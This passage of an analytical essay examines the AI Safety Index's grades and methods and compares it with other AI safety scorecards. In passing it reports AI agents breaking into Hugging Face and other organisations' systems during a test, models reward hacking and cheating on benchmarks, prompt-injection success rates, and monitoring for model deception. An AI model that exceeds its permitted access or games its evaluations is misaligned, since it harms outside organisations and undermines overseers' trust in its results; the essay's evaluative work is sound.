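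| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. Reviewers credited it with a more detailed framework, more testing and a greater willingness to discuss frontier risks after a change of leadership. But its grade for current harms fell from D+ to D-. One reviewer cited Meta's record on children's safety, including a jury finding that cost it $375 million. xAI dropped from fourth to seventh. Reviewers found big gaps in its testing and criticised it over reports that its Grok model had mass-produced sexual images of children.

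Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade for existential safety, a D+. The report's text says that no company exceeds a C-, which is true but makes the results sound better than they were. Reviewers found that even the top three companies had no explicit strategy for keeping very advanced AI under control. These companies did better than the others because they had published more relevant research and supported outside researchers.

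Reviewers also doubted the research itself. Interpretability research studies a model's internal workings and might reveal that the model is deceiving its users. One reviewer objected that "detection is not prevention" and that looking inside a model ignores the setting in which people use it. Other research monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but a reviewer considered that text an unreliable account of how the model reaches its answers.

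A reviewer raised a less familiar objection to alignment, the effort to make models do what people intend. The worst harms so far include suicides and cyberattacks, in which the model may have been too willing to agree with a vulnerable user or obey a malicious one. The objection is a fair warning against treating obedience as safety. Many alignment researchers would reply that a well-aligned model should refuse such requests, so the objection applies best to a narrow definition of alignment.

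**Testing.** Reviewers found that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship model chosen for the Index. Google DeepMind's grading sheet mentions early results from an outside laboratory trial, but they come from a report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro. Almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests, and some paid their outside testers. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing related to its internal use of a new model, and it disclosed that the testing finished after a period of broad internal use. Testing a model just before public release is too late to protect the company from dangers that arise while it uses the model internally.

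Reviewers objected to the weakened pause commitments in companies' safety frameworks and to the usual lack of numerical thresholds. They also often couldn't tell from the five published frameworks who could stop a release. OpenAI's executives can override its Safety Advisory Group. Google DeepMind has not made clear which internal body could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Reviewers considered xAI's thresholds non-binding in practice because no procedure connects crossing one to a release decision.

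**Governance and openness.** Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published whistleblowing policies, and reviewers found that a good policy did not guarantee that whistleblowers were treated well. They marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising the company, and Alibaba Cloud for retaliating against someone who reported a sexual assault. Anthropic was the only company to publish both its system prompts and a specification of how its models should behave.

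Reviewers also compared what executives said with what their companies did. They thought Google had been largely uncooperative on policy despite the public statements of Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. They criticised OpenAI for its shifting positions on state laws, including its opposition to SB 53.

### How the companies responded

Companies have said little in public about particular grades. After the Winter 2025 edition, a Google DeepMind spokesperson promised that the company would keep improving safety and governance "at pace with capabilities", The American Bazaar reported. xAI sent an apparently automated reply that read "Legacy media lies". OpenAI replied that it shares its frameworks and evaluations, invests heavily in safety research and tests its models rigorously. Reviewers had already given it credit for this work, and the statement doesn't address their complaint that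 OpenAI's thresholds were hard to measure or enforce.

After it came last in 2026, Mistral made a more substantial objection, telling Axios that the Index penalises companies that publish their models' weights. Businesses that use Mistral's models can adapt them and add the safety controls their work requires, so Mistral doesn't think the developer should make all those decisions. It also warned against letting a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else.

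The objection has some merit, because one indicator is whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards by retraining its model, which is much harder once anyone can download the weights. But if reviewers had given Mistral 1.7 for current harms, the value of the C- that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received, its overall score would have risen only to between about 0.50 and 0.61, which is above DeepSeek's but still an F. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* notes that all three Chinese companies in the Index also make open models, and all three scored higher than Mistral.

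A company that releases its model weights can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, or answer a survey. Tegmark said the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting a response.

Tegmark also told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside the companies, and he took responses from more than half of them as a sign that they cared. Interest in the survey was low at first, but five companies answered it in Winter 2025 and five in Summer 2026, when Meta joined and xAI dropped out, so participation has stopped growing for now.

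## What a safety grade measures and what it misses

A company can gain credit in the AI Safety Index by answering the survey, without changing its models. That part of the grade rewards disclosure. Other parts may reflect what the company does, how well its safeguards work, or how much harm its products cause. A company can do well on one of these four measures and badly on another. For example, it might publish a good testing policy and ignore it, or follow the policy and still release a model that criminals learn to exploit.

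### Sorting the indicators

The table sorts the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators into disclosure and conduct, based on the institute's definitions. An indicator counts as disclosure if a company can satisfy it with words alone, by publishing information, writing a policy or signing a pledge. It counts as conduct if the company has to do more, such as run a trial or pay people who report faults. The shares give all the indicators in a domain equal weight, though the institute doesn't require reviewers to do so.

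| What the indicator mainly reflects | Number of indicators | Share of the overall score | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 17 | 47% | Content of the safety framework; system prompts; signing the EU Code |
| Conduct | 15 | 44% | Human uplift trials; outside testing; lobbying |
| How well safeguards work | 4 | 7% | Results on safety benchmarks |
| Harm | 1 | 2% | Reported incidents and the company's response |

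Disclosure and conduct make up about nine tenths of the score. Some of the sorting is debatable. For example, the conduct row includes privacy protection, watermarks and defences against retraining, which could also count as safeguards. Moving them would raise the safeguards' share only to 13%.

All four indicators of how well safeguards work are benchmark results. Reviewers thought that passing these tests shows only "basic functionality", and the institute itself advises treating the results as a floor. High scores may also mostly reflect a model's general capability, as Casper and colleagues warn.

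The one indicator of harm covers publicly reported incidents and how the company handled them, but not the rate of harm per conversation. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will feature in more lawsuits than one with a few thousand, even if each conversation is equally safe. The Future of Life Institute also thinks its evidence probably understates the harm, because effects such as AI-associated psychosis or damage to education are hard to count and hard to trace to one company.

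A company sometimes does better on one kind of evidence than on another. Alibaba Cloud received an F for risk assessment but a C- for current harms, where reviewers found its benchmark results "stronger than expected". xAI, unlike OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publishes many of its system prompts, yet it received an F for current harms. It began publishing them in 2025 after unauthorised changes to them led its Grok model to censor political content and, months later, to make racially charged statements.

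A single letter grade for a company also can't show how its models differ. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, launched a tracker in December 2026 that runs 17 benchmarks on individual models. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026), Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a reward hacking rate of 62.8%, meaning it exploited loopholes to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 0.8%. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, did best against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attackers given up to 15 attempts succeeded against it 2.3% of the time.

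Someone choosing a Google model to read customers' emails would learn more from these figures than from the C that Google DeepMind received for current harms. The Index also graded an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in production.

### Taking companies at their word

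The Future of Life Institute admits it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the high stakes. Many of the 15 conduct indicators therefore reflect what companies report doing. Investigative journalism fills some gaps, especially on military contracts and the treatment of whistleblowers, but reporters seldom get to observe safety tests.

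The entries on the Seoul commitments depend heavily on how companies describe themselves. Anthropic told the institute that it had fully implemented most of the policies in its safety framework. Meta's entry uses the same words, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind are listed as still in progress. A demanding framework takes longer to implement than an easy one, so a company that promised less may be able to report more progress. Meta's entry therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it is ahead of OpenAI.

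The grade leaves out some practices altogether. The institute can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely publish this. It looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models, but a company could test carefully whether its model can hack a bank and still leave the weights where a thief could copy them. The thief could then retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and much of the work that earned the company its grade would no longer protect anyone.

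This omission arises because the institute concentrated on indicators where it could identify meaningful differences between companies. That is sensible for comparing companies, but it leaves out an important practice if every company keeps it secret.

The institute also concedes that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. A company that tests its models thoroughly and publishes nothing looks the same as one that doesn't test. Economists have an argument for treating the two alike. If outsiders assume the worst about silent companies, any company whose practices are better than the worst gains by revealing them, so only the worst stay silent.

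That argument assumes that disclosure carries little risk for companies and that they care about the grade, but neither is certain. Details of a test may help attackers or rivals, and a written admission may help someone suing the company. Mistral ignored repeated requests to answer the survey, so it may not think the grade matters. Silence is therefore some evidence of weak practice, but weaker evidence than an F suggests.

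Answering candidly can count against a company. OpenAI said in the survey that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body about serious incidents, and the Future of Life Institute included this in the evidence it gave to reviewers. Mistral's entry on the same point reads "No information found". A reviewer might mark OpenAI down more than Mistral, although Mistral's practice could be the same or worse.

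For the three Chinese companies, the corresponding entries describe what Chinese law requires them to report but give no evidence of whether they have reported anything. The institute acknowledges that these companies' ratings largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment. Their grades may therefore combine a company's own practice with mandatory rules that it might not follow.

### How small a difference matters

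OpenAI's fall from C+ to C in Summer 2026 means little, because its score dropped by only 0.03 and replacing a single reviewer could lower a score by more than that. If five reviewers grade a domain and someone who grades a full letter lower replaces one of them, the domain's average falls by 0.2 and the overall score by 0.033. The panel did change before that edition, when two reviewers left and one joined.

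The fall of 0.03 also masks larger changes in individual grades. OpenAI's grades went down in risk assessment, governance and information sharing, and up in current harms and existential safety. Six of the eight companies in both editions received a lower grade for risk assessment than before, and Z.ai dropped from a D+ to an F. It seems likelier that reviewers became stricter, or expected more because the models had become more dangerous, than that six companies became worse at testing within about half a year. Comparing companies within one edition is therefore more reliable than comparing one company's grades over time.

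Even within one edition, many differences in rank mean little. Improving by a full letter grade in one domain adds 0.17 to a company's overall score. In Winter 2025, that would have moved DeepSeek from seventh place (1.02) past xAI in fourth (1.17).

The gap between the top three and the rest is much more solid. In Summer 2026, Google DeepMind was 0.69 points ahead of Meta, which would have needed to score a full letter grade higher in about four of the six domains to catch up. Anthropic's score has varied by only 0.03 points over the last three editions, which suggests that the panel's average is less erratic than it might be, although returning reviewers may remember their earlier grades.

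Outsiders can't measure how far the reviewers agree, because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. If three of five reviewers give a company an F and the other two give it a C, the average is 0.8, a D-. The company would get the same grade if all five chose D-, so the final grade doesn't show whether the panel was divided or unanimous. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, reported how often the two scorers in their study of the White House commitments agreed.

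The published comments suggest some disagreement among reviewers. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others counted it in these companies' favour that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower there. The Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers explicitly weighed military use, one of the new indicators, only for Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral also pursue defence partnerships.

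Keeping each reviewer's grades confidential is reasonable, because some reviewers may need research access from the companies they grade, and they can be franker if nobody knows which grades they gave. But the institute could show readers how much the reviewers disagreed, without naming anyone, by publishing the highest and lowest grade in each domain or a measure of the grades' spread.

### Does the result depend on the weights?

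Someone who cares mainly about catastrophic risk might count only risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety, instead of weighting all six domains equally. The next table averages the published Summer 2026 letter grades for those three domains and, separately, for the other three.

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment, safety frameworks, existential safety | Current harms, governance, information sharing |
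|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.10 | 3.00 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 1.97 | 2.23 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.77 | 2.13 |

The order stays the same under either choice, but Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrinks from 0.38 to 0.13 in the domains closest to catastrophic risk. Most of its overall lead comes from openness, governance and current harms.

Even the lead of 0.13 is uncertain, because it is calculated from rounded letter grades. If the institute rounds each domain's average down, as its published scores suggest, Anthropic's true average for the three risk domains is between 2.10 and 2.33, and OpenAI's is between about 2.02 and 2.34. OpenAI might therefore be slightly ahead. Google DeepMind's average could be at most 1.90, so it would still be third.

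The choice of domains has a larger effect on how bad the grades look. The Future of Life Institute notes that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address strategies for existential risk, and says it included them as a graded domain because prominent researchers consider such planning urgent. The headline finding is that no company did better than a C+, but without this domain, in which every company did badly, Anthropic's score would rise to about 2.9, a B-.

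That doesn't make the finding wrong. Readers who take loss of control seriously will think a company with no plan for it deserves a low grade, however open it is about its prompts, while those who consider the danger remote will think the same domain penalizes companies for not preparing for it. Averaging can't settle this disagreement, and it also hides the question of whether good work in one area can compensate for a serious weakness in another. It shouldn't if that weakness alone can cause a disaster. An A for information sharing raises a company's overall score as much as an A for risk assessment, even if the company openly describes safeguards that don't work.

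### Can a campaigner grade fairly?

The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the Index, also campaigns for binding rules. In early 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar national campaign for AI safety regulation, and in September it joined the coalition that asked Senate leaders for mandatory standards. Its summary nevertheless describes the Index as an "impartial" evaluation.

Three of the ten information-sharing indicators are closest to the institute's own interests: whether a company answers its survey, the company's stance on safety regulation, and endorsement of the October 2025 superintelligence statement, which the report calls the institute's. A fourth, on whether executives talk publicly about extreme risks, could also reward agreement with the institute. Mistral's head, Arthur Mensch, has called the pursuit of AGI a "pseudo-religious endeavor" and argues that big companies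 exaggerate existential risks to obtain rules that keep out competitors. If he is right, Mistral loses credit on this indicator because he was honest.

The best argument for counting a company's lobbying and its leaders' statements in a safety grade is that they are evidence of how it behaves. A company that publicly promises outside testing while paying lobbyists to defeat a law requiring it gives people reason to doubt the promise. For example, OpenAI's Sam Altman urged the US Senate in 2023 to adopt licensing and external audits, but in 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, partly because it would have required outside evaluations and incident reports. In 2025 Altman told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous".

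This defence applies better to inconsistency than to opposition to a bill. Someone can sincerely think a bill is badly written and still run careful tests. The Future of Life Institute says it tracks lobbying partly to see which firms take "a proactive stance on raising the bar for sensible protections", which comes close to assuming that the bills are sensible.

The evidence on lobbying is also open to interpretation. Reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53, but the institute's grading sheet lists the company's position on the bill as "No public stance". The sheet also quotes an OpenAI letter urging California to align with federal and global frameworks instead of adding its own requirements. Reviewers could reasonably have read the letter as opposition, but a company disputing its grade could reasonably ask which description they used. For Google and Meta, the sheet's evidence on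 the Illinois audit law is that a trade association they both belong to opposed it, which is weaker evidence than a statement from the companies themselves.

These indicators have limited influence on the scores. If reviewers weighed everything in the domain equally, the three indicators would make up 5% of the overall score, a difference of about 0.2 points between the best and worst possible results. Leaving out the whole information-sharing domain wouldn't change the order of the top four companies. Z.ai answered the survey, and its chief executive was the only head of a graded company to sign the superintelligence statement, but it still received a D for information sharing, the same as xAI and Alibaba Cloud, which did neither.

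The institute's other defence is that the grades are set by outside experts, whom it says it selected for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. This protects against some bias, since reviewers whom no company pays have no financial reason to grade leniently. But the institute chooses both the reviewers and the evidence they see, and several reviewers have public views on regulation. Sneha Revanur leads a group that campaigns for AI rules. David Krueger initiated a well-known statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In a comment the Future of Life Institute published with the Summer 2026 grades, he called companies' lack of progress "scandalous".

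Experts who study a danger often become alarmed by it, so their alarm doesn't disqualify them. A panel that also included people who think these risks are exaggerated might give higher grades for existential safety, though it wouldn't necessarily rank the companies differently. The public also hears about the grades largely through the institute. When the Winter 2025 edition appeared, for example, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that reviewers had found the lack of plans for controlling superintelligence "jarring".

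According to the report's conclusion, the panel that gave the grades also thinks the credibility of frontier AI safety can no longer rest on self-governance. The low grades may well support that view, but the grades and the panel's view aren't separate pieces of evidence, because they come from the same people.

### Did the grades predict what happened next?

OpenAI led the risk assessment domain in the Summer 2026 edition because reviewers judged its range of tests the broadest. The institute published the grades on 7 July, and four days later OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face during a test. If a good risk assessment grade is meant to identify companies less likely to have such accidents, it seems to have failed in this case.

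The episode doesn't settle the matter, for three reasons. One is exposure. The attack happened during an evaluation of hacking ability, and a company that runs a larger number of dangerous tests has more chances for one to go wrong. Suppose one company runs 1,000 such tests a year with a 0.2% chance of an escape in each, while another runs 50 with a 2% chance. The first company can expect two escapes a year and the second one, even though the first company's risk per test is a tenth as high.

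A company's accident record also depends on how capable its models are. A weak model can't break into a well-defended system even if its developer takes no precautions. The companies at the top of the Index build some of the most capable models, so they can have serious accidents that Mistral perhaps couldn't have yet. A clean record at a less advanced company may reflect the limits of its models.

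A company's candour affects which of its accidents become known. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the highest overall scores, have both admitted that their agents entered other organisations' systems. If the careful company in the example reports both of its escapes and the other company reports only half of its own, the careful company's public record will look four times as bad instead of twice as bad. Companies with weak monitoring may also have had escapes they never noticed.

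The grades were less wrong than the ranking. OpenAI's leading grade for risk assessment was only a C+. One of the institute's indicators that bears more directly on an escape, whether a company monitors and controls its models during internal use, counts towards a different domain, existential safety. OpenAI received a D+ in that domain, which was the joint highest grade of any company but still low enough to be a warning.

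The written comments on OpenAI's late outside testing came closer still. Reviewers warned that the risks of using a new model internally had gone largely unassessed, and the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate them earlier. The agents that attacked Hugging Face included an unreleased model that OpenAI had not monitored. The match is imperfect because the reviewers were worried about employees using a new model, while the attack took place in a hacking test. Still, the comments would have prepared a reader for the July attack better than the ranking alone.

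The Index's grade for xAI may have predicted later harm. xAI was the only company to get an F for current harms in the Winter 2025 edition, and by the following summer reviewers were criticising the company over reports that Grok had mass-produced sexual images of children. But Grok had already caused trouble before the Winter 2025 grade, so further trouble was not hard to predict.

A proper test would compare the grades with incidents over the following year, adjusted for how many risky tests each company ran and how many people used its products. With only nine companies, the correlation between the grade and incident rankings would have to be about 0.7 or higher to be unlikely to arise by chance. The test would also need mandatory incident reports from every company, with the company named. California's summaries are anonymised, so outsiders won't be able to use them to match incidents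 to grades.

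## Whether different scorecards agree

Until outsiders can compare grades with reported incidents, they can at least compare the AI Safety Index with other scorecards. Suppose two companies seem equally likely to be the safer one, and a rater who is right 80% of the time picks one of them. The probability that this company is safer is now 80%. If a second, equally accurate rater independently picks the same company, the probability rises to 94%, because both raters are unlikely to make the same mistake. If the second rater always copies the first, the probability stays at 80%, and if the second rater copies half the time, agreement raises it to about 86%.

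Even independent raters can agree for reasons unrelated to safety. If both give higher scores for long policy documents, they will favour the same companies whether or not those companies are safe. Agreement is more convincing when the raters use different kinds of evidence, such as when one reviews company policies and the other tests models.

### What the other scorecards rate

SaferAI, a nonprofit specialising in AI risk management, rates only safety frameworks. In December 2025 it published scores for the twelve companies in METR's comparison, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria form four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% if it addresses the criterion moderately well, and 100% if it meets the highest standard.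 Firm commitments score higher than wording that lets the company decide later.

Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, while the median was 18%. A framework that copied the best company on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an unrealistic standard can't be the only reason for the low scores. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%, but its involvement is still a reason for some caution about G42's place.

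These ratings are based on what each framework says, so a company can earn credit for defining a threshold that is too high to be useful, or for a promise it doesn't keep. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but released Grok 4 without a system card. SaferAI rated Anthropic's policy as it stood in May 2025, before Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to pause.

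Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, including the training data, the computing power and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in May 2024 to 40 in December 2025, when IBM came first with 95 and xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. IBM isn't among the nine frontier developers in the AI Safety Index, and its transparency score doesn't show how well it would control a dangerous model.

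AI Lab Watch, run by Zach Stein-Perlman, scores AI companies by percentage in separate areas of conduct. The July 2025 version gave Anthropic 35% and OpenAI 32% for sharing information about risks, but Google DeepMind 13% and Meta 0% (Stein-Perlman, 2025). Another category covers whether companies have planned for dangerous capabilities arriving soon and safety proving difficult. Google DeepMind scored highest there, with 26%, while Anthropic had 14% and OpenAI, Meta and xAI had 0%.

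Other scorecards test models directly. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) built *HELM Safety* from five benchmarks covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. They wanted to give every major model the same tests because developers had been choosing which safety results to report.

The newest scorecard is the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines five evaluations of whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. It covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, and leaves out subjects like bias and manipulation, where people disagree about the right answer. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services but runs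 open models without any separate safety filter. This is realistic, because someone who downloads a model can leave the filter off, but the index therefore compares whole products with bare models.

### The ranks side by side

The table ranks five companies against one another and leaves out any others that a scorecard covers. An equals sign marks a tie. The HELM row uses one model from each company. Artificial Analysis has no row because it scores individual models rather than companies.

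| Scorecard | Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | July 2026 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| AI Safety Index | December 2025 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| SaferAI, safety frameworks | December 2025 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Transparency Index | December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| AI Lab Watch, sharing risk information | July 2025 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
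| AI Lab Watch, planning | July 2025 | 2 | 3= | 1 | 3= | 3= |
| HELM Safety | November 2025 | 2 | 1 | 3= | 3= | 5 |

Anthropic ranks above Meta and xAI in every row, and OpenAI never ranks below either of them. The order in the middle is much less stable. Google DeepMind ranks first, second, third and fourth in different rows.

Rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 when they are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated. The AI Safety Index of December 2025 has a rank correlation of 0.7 with SaferAI's ratings and 0.8 with the Transparency Index. Five companies can be ranked in only 120 ways, so correlations this high can arise by chance. A random ranking would have a correlation of at least 0.7 with the AI Safety Index about one time in nine, and at least 0.8 one time in 15.

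The sources also overlap. The AI Safety Index takes its indicators for safety frameworks, and the evidence for them, from SaferAI. The Future of Life Institute (2025) also gave its reviewers the HELM results as an indicator, so neither SaferAI's scorecard nor HELM is an independent check on the AI Safety Index. AI Lab Watch and the Transparency Index are more independent, but they too rely heavily on what companies publish, so a company that describes its work well has an advantage on all of them.

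Better corroboration comes from tests that the Index's reviewers could not have seen, because the institute stopped collecting evidence for the Summer 2026 edition on 3 June. In late July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reported that the safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held, while those on Google's and xAI's did not. iAfrica reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places for avoiding reward hacking in Gray Swan's December 2026 tracker, and that xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time. These results support the Index's placing of Anthropic and OpenAI above xAI, but they concern the behaviour of models and can't confirm the Index's grades for governance or its view of how companies control models internally.

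### Why the ranks differ

The raters disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind mainly because they examined different things. SaferAI put Meta ahead, by 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework described threats and later monitoring more explicitly, while Google DeepMind's left more to the company's discretion. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said that Google scored low despite doing good safety research because its policies contained few solid commitments. The Index and AI Lab Watch also credit research and testing, and both put Google DeepMind well ahead.

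Most of the disagreement disappears when the comparison covers only frameworks. In the July 2025 edition of its Index, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C for their frameworks and the other three companies a D+. SaferAI's scores divide the companies into the same two groups. But the Index used SaferAI's evidence for these grades, so the match shows little more than that different people read the same evidence alike.

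SaferAI's history also suggests that the choice of evidence matters. Its first ratings, in October 2024, drew on all public documents, including research papers and system cards. *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* reports that SaferAI rated Meta "very weak" and Google DeepMind "weak", and gave xAI 0 out of 5. SaferAI later assessed only frameworks, partly because the old method favored companies that publish a lot. Meta then overtook Google DeepMind. The change of method can't fully explain the new ratings, because Meta and xAI also published frameworks between the two sets of ratings.

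Meta's lead over Google DeepMind is also small. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 12% for governance, its weakest group. Raising that score to 16% would put the company back above Meta, and it could probably do this by turning a few discretionary phrases into promises. That change would barely affect its place in the Transparency Index, where Google already ranks above OpenAI because the index counts disclosures about how a company builds its models as well as about their dangers.

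Differences of judgement are easiest to see when two raters assess similar questions at the same time. In July 2025 both AI Lab Watch and the Index assessed whether companies had plans for very advanced AI. AI Lab Watch rated Google DeepMind's planning above Anthropic's, while the Index gave Anthropic a D for existential safety and Google DeepMind a D-. The two categories don't match exactly, but both cover largely public plans, so the raters probably differed over how much credit a weak plan deserves. They agreed that OpenAI deserved none, and it received a zero from AI Lab Watch and an F from the Index.

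The two scorecards also ranked the companies differently on openness. AI Lab Watch gave xAI 28% for sharing information about risks, more than twice Google DeepMind's score, while the Index gave Google DeepMind a B for information sharing and xAI a C+. The Index's domain is broader, so the results may again differ because the raters examined different things.

### How one test or one weight can decide a rank

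Differences in a benchmark average can come mostly from one component, which makes them narrower evidence than they appear. The average HELM scores for the five companies' models ranged from 0.84 for xAI to 0.98 for OpenAI. Nearly all of that gap came from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests on which OpenAI's model scored 0.98 and xAI's scored 0.40. Without HarmBench, the five averages would lie between about 0.95 and 0.98, and Anthropic and OpenAI would tie.

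Scores also depend on the weight given to each kind of error. A model that refused everything would never help an attacker but would be useless, so Artificial Analysis scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, with more weight on the first. One of the score's five components is a version of *FORTRESS* (2025), a test that pairs each dangerous request with a harmless counterpart. The original *FORTRESS* results, for models that are now old, show how much the weighting matters.

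| Model | Risk score for harmful requests | Score for refusing harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |

Lower is better in both columns. If both kinds of error count equally, OpenAI's o1 averages about 13.4 and does better than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which averages 17.9. Claude does better only if harmful help makes up more than about 69% of the total weight. A hospital choosing a chatbot for medical questions might reasonably prefer o1, and a government worried about weapons might reasonably prefer Claude.

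Refusal rates may be the wrong thing to measure. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic published a paper in November 2026 questioning whether a model's answers to isolated prompts, or how often it refuses, are a good guide to how it behaves in real use. A model might refuse a dangerous request and then answer it after the user rephrases it several times. Artificial Analysis includes an evaluation with common adversarial techniques, and it plans more sophisticated ones. An agent that breaks into another company's computers while pursuing an ordinary goal is a different problem, because nobody asked it for anything harmful.

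The newer model scorecards may also agree more than their evidence justifies. NVIDIA and Microsoft developed the risk classification behind the Artificial Analysis index, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). The classification covers cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias. Gray Swan, one of Artificial Analysis's partners, developed 12 new tests with NVIDIA, and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists the same five areas for them.

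NVIDIA sells chips to AI developers and publishes its own models, so it has an interest in which risks become standard. There is little sign that its results have benefited from this. Its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable model in Gray Swan's test of hidden instructions, where attackers succeeded 94.3% of the time. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. The shared classification is a subtler problem, because a danger missing from it could go unmeasured on both scorecards.

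### Disagreement among raters in finance

Investors who use ESG ratings have faced a similar problem for longer. Several competing agencies sell these ratings, which assess a company's environmental and social conduct and its governance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings of six agencies, including MSCI, Sustainalytics and Refinitiv. The correlation between two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, while credit ratings from different agencies correlate at more than 0.9.

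To find out why, Berg and his colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and divided the disagreement into three parts:

- **Measurement, 56%.** Agencies assess the same thing with different indicators. One might judge a company's treatment of workers by staff turnover, another by the number of lawsuits over employment.
- **Scope, 38%.** Agencies include different things. One might count lobbying while another ignores it.
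- **Weight, 6%.** Agencies disagree about how much each category should matter.

ESG agencies would have disagreed almost as much if they had all used the same weights, so adjusting the formulas of AI scorecards may do little to reconcile them. Scope seems to matter more among the AI scorecards than it did in finance, because some rate only frameworks or only models, while every ESG agency tries to rate the whole company. Five companies are too few to calculate properly how much scope, weights and other factors each contribute to the disagreement among AI scorecards.

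The AI scorecards' correlations of 0.7 and 0.8 don't show that AI raters have solved the problem. Berg and his colleagues compared hundreds of firms, many of them presumably quite similar, whereas the AI comparison includes companies as different as Anthropic and xAI, which almost any sensible rater would score differently. The AI raters disagree on the harder cases, such as how Google DeepMind compares with Meta.

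Credit ratings probably agree so well because everyone can see whether a borrower repays. An agency that misjudges defaults eventually loses credibility, and it can use the record to correct its methods. ESG raters have no comparable single event to predict, and AI safety raters have even less evidence to check their ratings against.

Berg and his colleagues also found that an agency that thinks well of a company overall tends to score it higher in individual categories. The same could happen when one reviewer grades Anthropic or xAI in several domains of the AI Safety Index. A company's grades in those domains would then support one another less than they seem to. The institute could test for this by having some reviewers grade a single domain using evidence with the company's name removed, though specialists would often recognise the company anyway.

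## What the grades say about law versus self-regulation

People who want binding rules for frontier AI often cite the low grades in the AI Safety Index. The press release for the Winter 2025 edition, Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025), quotes Max Tegmark's complaint that American AI companies remain "less regulated than restaurants" and keep lobbying against binding standards. The argument behind such remarks has four steps:

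1. The grades are low.
2. The grades track safety.
3. The grades are low because the rules are voluntary.
4. Binding rules would therefore make the companies safer.

The scorecards support the first claim well, since SaferAI's marks are low too. They give the second some support. The gap between the top three companies and the rest is solid, but most of each grade reflects disclosure and reported conduct rather than results. The third and fourth claims are about causes, so testing them requires comparing companies that face binding rules with similar companies that don't, or the same companies before and after a law. The institute did not design the Index for either comparison.

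A law could also raise grades without making anyone safer. If all the indicators in a domain count equally, nearly half of the overall score reflects disclosure. If a company earns 1.0, a D, on every indicator, and a new law makes it publish enough to earn 3.0 on the disclosure indicators, its overall score rises to about 1.9, a C-, even though its models and safeguards haven't changed. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Index's own reviewers warn that new laws will matter only if authorities enforce them rigorously and companies can't treat them as "box-ticking exercises".

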